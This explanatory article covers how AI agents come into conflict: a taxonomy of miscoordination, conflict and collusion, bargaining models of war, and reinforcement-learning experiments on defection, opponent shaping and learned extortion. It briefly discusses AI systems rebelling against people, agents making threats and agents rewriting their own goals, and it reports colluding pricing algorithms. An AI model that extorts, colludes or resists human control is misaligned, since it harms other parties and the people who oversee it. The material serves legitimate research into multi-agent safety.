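# How today's AI agents could come into conflict with one another, and which of their technical properties matter

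## What is meant by conflict between AI systems?

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and pursues a task or a reward over many steps. Researchers say two agents are in conflict when they have different goals and end up with an outcome that is worse for both than another they could have reached. This definition covers wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a shared lake. It does not require hostility, since two programs can waste each other's effort for hours while each does what its owner asked.

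### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into three kinds, based on whether the agents' goals agree and whether anybody wanted the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens between agents that share a goal. Drivers, for example, are safe if they all keep to the same side of the road, whether left or right, but not if they follow different conventions. Hammond and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model. They trained one copy on American rules, with drivers pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, with drivers pulling over to the left. The mixed pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. Two agents competing for a prize that only one can get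 do not share a goal in this sense, even though they want the same thing.

Conflict happens between agents whose goals partly agree and partly clash, a situation that game theorists call a mixed-motive game. The taxonomy's example is an automated assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This is slightly more convenient for that user, but if every assistant in town does the same, hardly anyone can book a table. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier, which is the set of outcomes where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. By this definition, two chess programs are never in conflict, because one side's gain is always the other's loss and so every outcome is on the frontier.

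Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else or breaks the rules. Many German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017 onwards, and margins rose by 28% in markets with only two competitors. Drivers would have been better off with a price war. It may be hard to say that such simple programs intend to collude, but drivers pay higher prices regardless of intent.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because the harm comes from agents competently pursuing their own objectives. Making every agent faithful to its owner is not enough to prevent conflict, because the agents will still have conflicting goals if their owners' interests conflict.

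The taxonomy also lists seven risk factors, which make any of these failures more likely and depend little on the agents' goals. They are private information, the pattern of connections between agents, the pressures that select some agents over others, feedback between agents that adapt to each other, difficulty making believable promises, goals or abilities that appear only in the group, and vulnerabilities to attack. Private information, for example, can cause failures between teammates as well as rivals.

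### The Prisoner's Dilemma and two relatives

Much of the experimental work on conflict uses small games, most often the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, where defecting means helping oneself at the other's expense. The name comes from a story in which the police offer each of two suspects a lighter sentence for informing on the other. The usual payoffs are shown below, with the first player's points listed first.

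| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gets a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Because defecting is better either way, two players who reason like this get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

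It is also the only one of the four outcomes off the Pareto frontier, so it is the only one that counts as conflict under the definition above. The 5 to 0 result doesn't count, because nobody can raise the loser's score without lowering the winner's. The definition covers wasteful outcomes, whether or not they are fair, so an experiment can find an agent that its partners exploit in every round without finding any conflict.

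The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of a class of games called social dilemmas, in which each party has some reason to defect but all lose if all defect. Many later authors use the definition given by the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache. Let *R* be the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* the punishment for mutual defection, *T* the temptation to defect against a cooperator, and *S* the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. A game is a social dilemma if *R* > *P*, *R* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and at least one of *T* > *R* and *P* > *S* holds. The third condition means that steady cooperation yields more than taking turns exploiting each other (6 versus 5 with the payoffs in the table). The last two inequalities correspond to two motives for defecting, greed (*T* > *R*) and fear (*P* > *S*), and the Prisoner's Dilemma contains both.

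In Stag Hunt, fear is the only reason not to cooperate. Each player does best by cooperating if the other does too, but a player who cooperates alone gets the worst result. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the only reason not to cooperate is greed. Each driver gains by driving on if the other swerves, but they crash if neither swerves.

### Two families of systems

A reinforcement learner is an agent that learns its behaviour from reward. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent. When two such agents interact, the first agent's expected reward, V₁(π₁, π₂), depends on both its own policy, π₁, and the other's, π₂. Which actions are good for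 one agent therefore changes as the other learns. The simplest algorithms ignore this and treat the other agent as part of the environment. Others estimate how their own agent's actions will change what the other agent learns, a technique called opponent shaping.

A language-model agent goes through more stages of training. Its network first learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, including what people have written about haggling, revenge and fair shares. Developers call this stage pretraining. They then train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model earns reward when a program can check the result, for example when a piece of code passes its tests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian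 government, attributes much of the recent skill of agents to this kind of training. Reward has therefore shaped both families of agent, but a language-model agent had already learned a great deal from human writing.

By itself, the model only produces text. Surrounding software, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. Reid and colleagues break the loop into three steps: the model plans, acts using a tool, and observes the outcome. A tool is anything outside the model that the agent can operate, such as a command line, an email account or a payment system. For example, an agent might be asked to repair a faulty web page. The model writes a command to open a file. The software runs the command and adds the file to the model's context, which is the text (instructions, history, messages and tool results) available to the model when it acts.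 The model writes a correction and requests a test run. The results show that two tests failed, so it tries again. At some points, the software may pause the loop until a person approves the next action.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, consists of a model, Claude, and a harness, which is everything else. According to Anthropic, the harness provides access to files and the command line, checks permissions, loads memory, and runs the loop itself. An agent can also start other agents. A subagent does part of the work and reports back to the agent that started it, whereas the members of what Anthropic calls an agent team share a task list and message one another directly.

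The model's weights normally don't change while the agent works. The agent stores what it learns in its context or in files, and loses that information when the software removes it. One model can also run as many agents at once, each with its own context. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) claims that agents differ from one another only in their context, scaffolding and underlying model.

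The goals of a language-model agent are harder to identify than those of a reinforcement learner, whose reward is a number that anyone with access to the program can look up. A language-model agent has instructions from its user and habits from its training, and no single number determines which of them prevails. If an experimenter tells the agent that mutual cooperation earns 3 points, the agent does not necessarily pursue those points. The line between miscoordination and conflict also depends on who gave each agent its instructions. Two copies of one model that are asked to tidy the same office calendar and undo each other's changes are miscoordinating, but the same clash is a conflict if they work for two managers who both need the large room at ten.

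### How often agents meet

Language-model agents now work in large numbers, mostly alongside one another rather than together. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

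*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a tenth of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, have three or more agents running at once at some point in a week. In one week in June 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one agent at a time, while 28.6% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more at once.

AI agents that run at the same time do not necessarily interact. Each Codex agent has a largely independent workspace, and Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* recommends running three to five parallel sessions, each with a separate working copy of the code, which keeps them from interfering with one another. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely build systems in which agents coordinate by design. The main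 exception was coding agents that hand parts of a job to workers. Agents that serve different people in one organisation may still affect each other through shared documents, calendars and code. The study drew on a limited set of informants, but Anthropic similarly said in August that true multi-agent systems are "still in their infancy". Agents do well when they can treat another agent as a tool with a defined input and output, but struggle when the other agent is a long-lived peer with its own goals.

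The potential for encounters between AI agents with different goals is growing fast. Epoch AI's research note series *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold. For now, though, there are far more agents than such encounters, so most of the evidence on how these encounters go has to come from experiments.

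### The 2020 research agenda

Researchers were already training reinforcement learners on social dilemmas in 2017. The first research programme on the wider question of what present-day systems can teach us about conflict between much more powerful ones came in 2020, in section 5 of Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, an agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation. "Transformative" here means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton aimed to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between such systems, including destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. Hammond and colleagues, who include Clifton, describe the agenda as highly relevant to their own taxonomy, which adds collusion and covers in more detail how failures happen.

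Clifton expected transformative systems to have quite different architectures from those of 2020, but gave two reasons for studying existing systems. Some features of deep learning might plausibly survive, which would make experiments on current systems directly relevant to later ones. Even if none survived, the work could help researchers prepare to study later systems. The first reason has held up fairly well so far, since the agents of 2026 are still deep networks shaped by reinforcement learning. But the agenda's technical examples are reinforcement learners with a reward and a policy, and an agent that takes its goal from a paragraph of instructions matches that description only loosely.

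The section proposed three lines of work. The first was learning in social dilemmas, which covers how agents might come to cooperate, for example through the threat of punishment, and how fast cooperation decays as they see less of each other's actions. The second was multi-agent training, in which agents develop by interacting with other agents. The open questions were whether these agents would pick up human bargaining habits, such as giving up some of their own gains to punish unfairness, and whether ordinary adversarial training, which deliberately exposes a system to hard cases, would reveal a readiness to make destructive threats. The third was decision theory, specifically which connections between its own choice and the rest of the world an agent takes into account. This becomes pressing when the other player is a near copy of the agent.

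### Technical properties that could matter

Eight properties of agents and their surroundings are candidates for explaining when conflict occurs. They take different forms in the two families.

| Property | In a reinforcement learner | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| What earns reward | The number that training raises: own points, or others' points as well | Rewards in past training, with the current instructions on top |
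| Modelling of others' learning | Whether the learning rule allows for the other's next update | Whether the model works out how the other will react and adapt |
| Memory | How many past moves the policy takes in | What the software keeps in context or in files |
| Sameness of weights | One policy in both seats, or two separate ones | Copies of one model, or different models |
| Permissions | The moves that the game allows | The files, accounts and commands within reach |
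| Communication | A signalling channel, if the game has one | Messages, forums, shared documents |
| Transparency | Whether one agent can inspect the other's policy | Whether one agent can read the other's code, instructions or reasoning |
| Persistence at a task | How long play lasts and how much later reward counts | How long the agent keeps going, and what it does about an obstacle |

Some of these properties are easy to isolate, because an experimenter can close a message channel or withdraw a permission without changing anything else. Others change together. A newer model differs from its predecessor in its weights, in the rewards that trained it and usually in its persistence, so if the two behave differently towards other agents, the comparison alone does not show which change was responsible.

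## Why would two agents fight when both lose by it?

War destroys part of what the parties are fighting over, so both sides would have been better off agreeing at the start to whatever division of territory the war ends in. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most accounts of why wars happen explain why a war might look attractive to one side, but not why the two sides fail to find a deal that both prefer. Fearon's answers apply fairly easily to AI agents, because they depend on what the parties know, want and can promise.

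### The bargaining range

Suppose agents A and B both want a prize worth 100, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 whatever the outcome. On average, fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A should accept any split that gives it more than 50, and B should accept any split that gives it more than 30, which leaves A less than 70. Both agents therefore do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 70 than they do by fighting.

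This interval is the bargaining range. If the prize is worth 1, it runs from *p* − *c*_A to *p* + *c*_B, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*_A and *c*_B are the two sides' costs of fighting. Its width is the sum of those costs, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. A stronger A gets a better deal but has no more reason to fight. If A won nine fights in ten, the range would run from 80 to 100.

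The result assumes that the parties don't enjoy gambling. An agent that does may turn down a safe 60 for a 60% chance of everything, whereas a cautious one would take less than 50 to avoid the risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, which is about AI systems that might rebel against people, recommends that AI companies test ways of making their models risk-averse about resources. Roughly, a cautious system would prefer to cooperate if it thought it was more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling, though this wouldn't restrain a system that was almost certain to win. The same caution should widen the range of deals that two AI agents would both prefer to fighting.

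The argument assumes that whoever decides to fight also bears the costs. Fearon set aside wars that leaders start because soldiers and citizens will bear the costs, but such cases are harder to set aside for AI. An agent whose reward counts the prize but not its owner's computing bill will act as if fighting were free. If both agents are like this, the range of deals both would accept shrinks to a single point, 60.

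### Private information and bluffing

If A believes it has a 0.8 probability of winning and B believes it has a 0.6 probability, A will demand at least 70 and B at least 50. These demands sum to 120, so no split satisfies both. A little optimism still leaves room for a deal, because peace saves 20. No split is acceptable to both only when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.2.

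Fearon pointed out that two rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate of each side's chance of winning. If they disagree, at least one of them must know something that the other doesn't. But then they could share what they know and find the range of settlements they both prefer to fighting, so a full explanation must also include why they don't.

The two agents fight because each can gain by bluffing. Suppose both agree that A's chance of winning is 0.6, but A doesn't know whether fighting would cost B 10 or 30. B will accept a demand of 70 in either case, and would accept 90 if its cost is 30. If A thinks 30 is more likely, it does better on average by demanding 90, even though B will fight if its cost is 10. B can't prevent that fight by announcing that its cost is 10, because it would say the same if its cost were 30.

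Japan was in this position before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced this, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

AI agents often have private information that other agents could exploit. A buyer's agent needs to know the highest price its owner will pay, and a seller's agent could take advantage of that number. Neither can normally see the other's context or weights. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to a war between people and artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human capabilities). It adds that AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret, which also seems true when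 one AI system faces another.

Language models can also be too optimistic about winning when neither side has private information. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate policy motions in pairs and privately asked each one, after every speech, how likely it was to win. The average answer was 73% before the models had seen any opposing arguments and 83% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their own chances above 75%. Hidden information can't explain much of this, since the debaters could read all the speeches from earlier rounds. Models that debated copies of themselves were also overconfident, starting at 64% and ending at 75%.

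In the worked example, two agents that each expected to win with probability 0.73 would each demand 63, and two copies at 0.64 would each demand 54, so neither pair could settle. When the experimenters told copies that their odds were exactly 50%, their confidence started at 50% and rose only to 57%. At 57%, each would demand 47, and a deal would be possible. The debates offered no option to settle, and the models are now old, but telling both sides the same odds is an easy remedy.

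Language models that negotiate with each other seem to lose more through delay than through failing to agree, at least when buying and selling. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which only the buyer knew how much demand there was for a product. The agents agreed in 98.9% of them, but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium for rational players. This delay consumed 21–34% of the available gains under the study's assumptions about how much value is lost by waiting. Private information alone can't explain the extra rounds, because the equilibrium already accounts for it. The study also varied how patient the prompt told each agent to be, and this explained 90% of the variation in how the two sides divided the gains. An owner can choose that setting without considering how much value delay really loses.

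Agreement was much rarer in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), where 330 of 1,080 trials ended without a deal. The agents escalated in every failed trial but in only 2.7% of the successful ones. This doesn't show that escalation caused the failures, since agents that keep raising their demands are already failing to agree.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

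Agents that agree on all the facts may still fight if they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the worked example, suppose A wins with probability 0.6 if both attack at once, 0.8 if A attacks first and 0.4 if B attacks first. A deal is safe from surprise attack only if it gives A at least 80 − 10 = 70 and B at least 60 − 10 = 50. These demands again sum to 120, though neither agent is wrong about anything. Both would prefer a 60–40 split to open war, but each would do even better by attacking first.

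Shifts in power cause similar trouble. Suppose A will switch to a more capable model next week, which will raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. A will then accept no less than 80, leaving B with 20 at most. Fighting today is worth 30 to B, so B does better by fighting now. A would willingly promise B a permanent 35 to prevent this, but next week it would gain by breaking the promise. If the prize is a stream of benefits lasting for years, nothing A can hand over this week will make up for B's later loss. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that the same mechanism can explain preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over things that confer future power, such as strategic territory. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power (here 30) is larger than what the parties would save by not fighting (here 20).

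In machine learning, such shifts can happen overnight, when an owner installs a new model or runs ten times as many copies. Promises are also fragile because a language-model agent may forget them when the software clears its context, and its owner can rewrite its instructions. A reinforcement learner in a one-round game usually has no action that would bind it to a promise.

Outside enforcement removes the problem. A marketplace can hold a payment until the goods arrive, and file permissions can stop an agent from taking back what it gave up. Repeated dealings also help if the agents remember them and the victim can survive the first betrayal. Agents might even be able to commit to a deal by showing each other their code.

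### Indivisible prizes

Two agents may fight because the prize can't be divided. If both need the same processor for the same hour, there may be no split between 50 and 70 they can agree on. Fearon accepted this explanation in principle but doubted that it often applies, since the parties can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts.

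Powell argued that indivisibility is another commitment problem. A and B could hold a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6. This is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more for each than a fight at the same odds. But the loser of the draw may decide to fight anyway. In software, a scheduler can often both run the lottery and enforce the result by giving only the winner access. A designer can also make a prize indivisible by accident, by giving a reinforcement learner no action for paying, sharing or waiting its turn.

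### Agents that want the other side to lose

So far, A and B have cared only about their own share. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines spite as wanting to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. This includes vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group. Fighting is less bad for a spiteful agent, because the other side's losses partly make up for its own.

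Suppose each agent values a unit lost by the other as much as *s* units gained for itself. A will then accept a share *x* only if *x* − *s*(100 − *x*) is at least 50 − 30*s*, its value for fighting. This gives a minimum of (50 + 70*s*)/(1 + *s*) for A, and the same reasoning gives (30 + 50*s*)/(1 + *s*) for B. At *s* = 0.5 the minimums are about 57 and 37, so the range of splits both would accept shrinks from 20 to about 7. At *s* = 1 only the 60–40 split is left, and neither agent prefers it to fighting. Moderate spite therefore doesn't cause a fight by itself in this example, but it means that much less optimism or mistrust is enough to cause one.

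Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce spite:

- If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, hurting a rival helps as much as doing well.
- Others may give in to an agent that they expect to fight at any cost, so training rewards the disposition to do so.
- A model that imitates people may pick up their habit of retaliating when it doesn't benefit them.
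- A useful habit may generalise badly. For example, agents may learn to answer any defection with endless punishment. If this threat deters everyone during training, no agent ever carries it out, and so nothing corrects its harshness.

Suggested remedies include scoring agents on absolute performance, filtering the examples they imitate, and replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills. An agent with a reputation for mildness might get worse offers, but Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

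An AI might also give itself such preferences. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that a general AI might change its own goals to become better at bargaining, promising and threatening. This would work only if others could at least partly observe those goals.

Researchers can measure something like vengefulness in current models. In the task used by *Outraged AI* (2025), a player sees someone divide 30 points between themselves and another person. The player can then give up as many as 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. *Outraged AI* concludes that language models put emotion before the points they lose when they enforce fairness. A model may punish the divider because it learned from human writing that punishing unfairness is right, rather than out of spite.

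### Would very capable agents settle everything?

Fighting is wasteful, so one might expect sufficiently capable agents to avoid it. Clifton takes this argument seriously in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series on whether technical work can reduce such conflict. Advanced AI systems could let their rivals inspect copies of them. They could make a treaty binding by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. If agents can prove their strength, disclosure might even spread by itself. The strongest agents would prove theirs, the strongest of the rest would then want to do the same, and eventually any agent that stayed silent would look weak. An agent with a secret vulnerability could reveal it only after the other side had committed to a deal.

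Clifton gives three reasons why agents may not become transparent enough to avoid conflict. They may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect other systems or design trustworthy successors. Even when agents can make themselves more transparent, doing so may take too long while rivals are racing ahead. And some systems may be so complex that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run simulations that take a lot of computing power. The first reason seems the most relevant to today's systems, because agents can already interfere with each other, but nobody can reliably determine a large model's intentions from its weights.

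Agents that were perfectly honest and could commit perfectly could still fail to agree. A might bind itself to accept no less than 65, and B to accept no less than 45, before either learns what the other has done. Each demand is compatible with the range of 50 to 70, but together they add up to 110, more than there is to divide. Clifton suggests fallback commitments, which move agents to another round of bargaining if their demands clash. Agents can also reach the same deadlock because they disagree about what is fair.

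There is some evidence that removing private information can make agents worse at reaching deals that benefit both sides. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, varied how much agents knew while keeping the markets, models and instructions the same. In one setting, three buyers and three sellers each named a single price simultaneously. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the others' values and costs ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact numbers. For Grok 4.7, the share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Agents with more information demanded better prices, and profitable trades failed because buyers offered less than sellers asked.

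More information sometimes helped. In a two-party trading game, exact values raised Claude Sonnet 5's result from 72% to 86% of the possible gains, but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 98% to 91%. The experiment isolates the effect of information well, and the agents didn't need to verify the values because their prompts contained the true ones. The differences between models must come from their training or design, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

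Some agents may also not want to settle. Clifton considers agents that care only about harming others, or that would rather punish forever than accept a second-best deal, but thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely. Milder forms of these preferences would still narrow the range of deals that both sides would accept.

Partial progress could even make matters worse, because an agent whose threats are more believable may make more of them. Loyalty to an owner doesn't guarantee good bargaining either, since a loyal agent might still lock in a disastrous commitment early on. Clifton therefore proposes a manual for the people who oversee such agents, explaining which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage.

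## What happens when reinforcement learners are trained side by side?

Two reinforcement learners, each trained to increase its own reward in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, will end up defecting, whatever strategies they start with. This happens even without private information, mistrust or spite.

### Why independent learners drift to defection

Suppose the first player cooperates with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the first player's expected payoff is

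*V*₁ = 3*pq* + 5(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* − *p* − *pq*.

The first player adjusts *p* in whichever direction raises *V*₁. The slope of *V*₁ in *p* is −(1 + *q*), which lies between −1 and −2, so cooperating less raises *V*₁ whatever the other player does. The second player's slope in *q* is −(1 + *p*), so it also learns to cooperate less. The slope of *V*₁ in *q* is 4 − *p*, which is at least 3, so the first player would gain more from its partner's cooperation than it loses by its own. But it can't adjust *q*, and an ordinary learning rule doesn't use that slope.

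If both players start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, each expects 2.25 points. If each then changes its probability by 0.1 times its slope, both probabilities fall to 0.35. The first player's change alone would have raised its expected score by 0.225, but the other's change alone would have lowered it by 0.525. With both changes, each player expects 1.93 points. After four such steps, neither player ever cooperates, and each gets 1 point.

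Repeating the game could make cooperation worthwhile, because a player can then respond to what the other did last time. The benefit depends on *r*, the second player's probability of cooperating after the first has cooperated minus its probability of cooperating after the first has defected. Cooperating still lowers the first player's reward by 1 + *q* now, but it adds about γ*r*(4 − *p*) from the next round, where the discount factor γ is the weight a learner gives to reward one round later. With γ = 0.96 and both players cooperating half the time, cooperation is worthwhile only if *r* is above about 0.45. A policy that starts out random has an *r* of zero on average, so early training usually pushes both players towards defection. Once both always defect, neither can gain by changing alone. Independent learning tends to arrive at this equilibrium, although *Multi-agent cooperation through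 learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the repeated game has better ones too. One is for both to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move.

Each learner's environment also keeps changing. A first player that always defects averages 3 points a round while the second player still cooperates half the time, but only 1 point once the second has learned to defect as well. What the first player has learned about the value of its moves goes out of date, partly because the second player learns from those moves. An independent learner observes only that its rewards have fallen.

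### Gathering and Wolfpack

Cooperating is a single move in a matrix game, but in most real disputes both cooperating and fighting take skill and time. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues therefore defined a sequential social dilemma in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In such a game, whole policies count as cooperating or defecting, and the payoffs between those policies satisfy the usual inequalities for a social dilemma. They trained pairs of independent learners on two of these games.

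In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple earns a point and grows back after a set delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earns nothing, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples grew back slowly and where a hit removed the rival for longer. When the rate of firing changed with training, it almost always rose. The agents learned to leave each other alone where apples were so plentiful that one agent couldn't pick them all.

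Leibo and colleagues then tested whether Gathering was a social dilemma. They took peaceful policies from the rich environments and aggressive ones from the poor environments, played them against each other and put the average scores into two-by-two tables. Most of the tables that met the definition of a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

In the game Wolfpack, two learning agents play wolves chasing a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius is rewarded. The reward can be larger when both wolves are nearby than when one captures the prey alone. The wolves learned to hunt together when this team bonus and the radius were large. Some pairs met first and then went after the prey, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

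Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, picking apples hardly depends on the rival, whereas hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting together takes skill, while a small network can manage hunting alone. The comparison isolates network capacity well because the rewards and rules stayed the same, but the standard network had only two layers of 32 units. For larger systems, the safest conclusion is that more capacity needn't always make agents more aggressive or always make them more cooperative.

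Agents that gave more weight to future reward defected more in both games, although valuing future reward is what makes tit-for-tat worthwhile in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Gathering, the likely reason is that firing at a rival brings a reward only later, once the rival is gone. The agents also acted only on their current view and had no record of earlier moves, so they had little means of rewarding restraint.

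### Learning that takes the other's learning into account

If independent learning leads to defection because each agent ignores the other's next update, an obvious remedy is for each agent to account for that update. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced a rule that does this, called LOLA, which was the first opponent-shaping method for deep reinforcement learners.

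Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies. A naive learner (the standard name for one that treats the other as fixed) raises *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner raises *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂*V*₂ is the step it expects a naive opponent to take next. Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η are step sizes. To a first approximation, the update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁*V*₁ + δη(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂.

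The first term is ordinary learning. The second multiplies how much the first player gains when the other's policy changes by how the first player's policy alters the direction in which the other will learn.

In a single round, this extra term doesn't encourage cooperation. With the payoffs above, the first factor is 4 − *p* and the second is −1, because the second player loses more by cooperating when the first cooperates more. Their product is negative, so LOLA pushes towards defection harder than naive learning does. With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used (−1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 and −3 when only one defects), the term is zero.

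When the game is repeated, the first player can also adjust how strongly its next move depends on the other's last one. If that strength is *r*, the second player's slope becomes roughly −(1 + *p*) + γ*r*(4 − *q*), which rises with *r* and can turn positive. The extra term now rewards the first player for becoming more responsive, because this teaches the other to cooperate. If this goes far enough, the first player ends up with something like tit-for-tat.

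In the experiments, each policy remembered only the previous round, so it consisted of five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, close to constant mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. LOLA pairs played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive pairs. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, LOLA still reached −1.17. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the discovery of tit-for-tat surprised the researchers.

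Both kinds of learner had the same game, rewards and memory, but LOLA had access to its opponent's parameters as well as a different learning rule. The main comparison therefore can't separate the effect of modelling the opponent's learning from the effect of transparency. A second game, the Coin Game, partly separates them. An agent gets a point for any coin it picks up, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes the other agent lose 2 points. LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to infer the parameters from behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%, which was still better than naive learners, who collected coins indiscriminately.

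### Extortion

An agent that can teach its partner to cooperate can also teach it to accept a bad deal. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that tie the two players' scores in a fixed proportion. Suppose one player, the extorter, plays so that its gain above 1 point a round is always three times its partner's. A partner that always defects gets 1 point a round, while one that always cooperates gets 1.91 and the extorter gets 3.73. Cooperating is therefore the partner's best reply, and a learner that follows its own reward will learn to cooperate.

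In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues trained an agent, M-FOS, that discovered this kind of extortion by itself. Each move M-FOS makes is a choice of policy for a whole repeated game. After each game, the opponent updates its own policy and M-FOS picks again, aiming for the highest total score over 100 games. It doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule, though in the small games it could see the opponent's current policy. The table gives average scores per round in their Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect.

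| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its opponent had become cooperative, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. The naive learner would have done better by defecting in every round, which can never score below −2, but its updates were too small to keep up with M-FOS. The table makes LOLA look easier to exploit than it was, because Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better result for each opponent. The version trained by a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best of many candidates, beat LOLA. The other version tied with LOLA at about −1.03 each.

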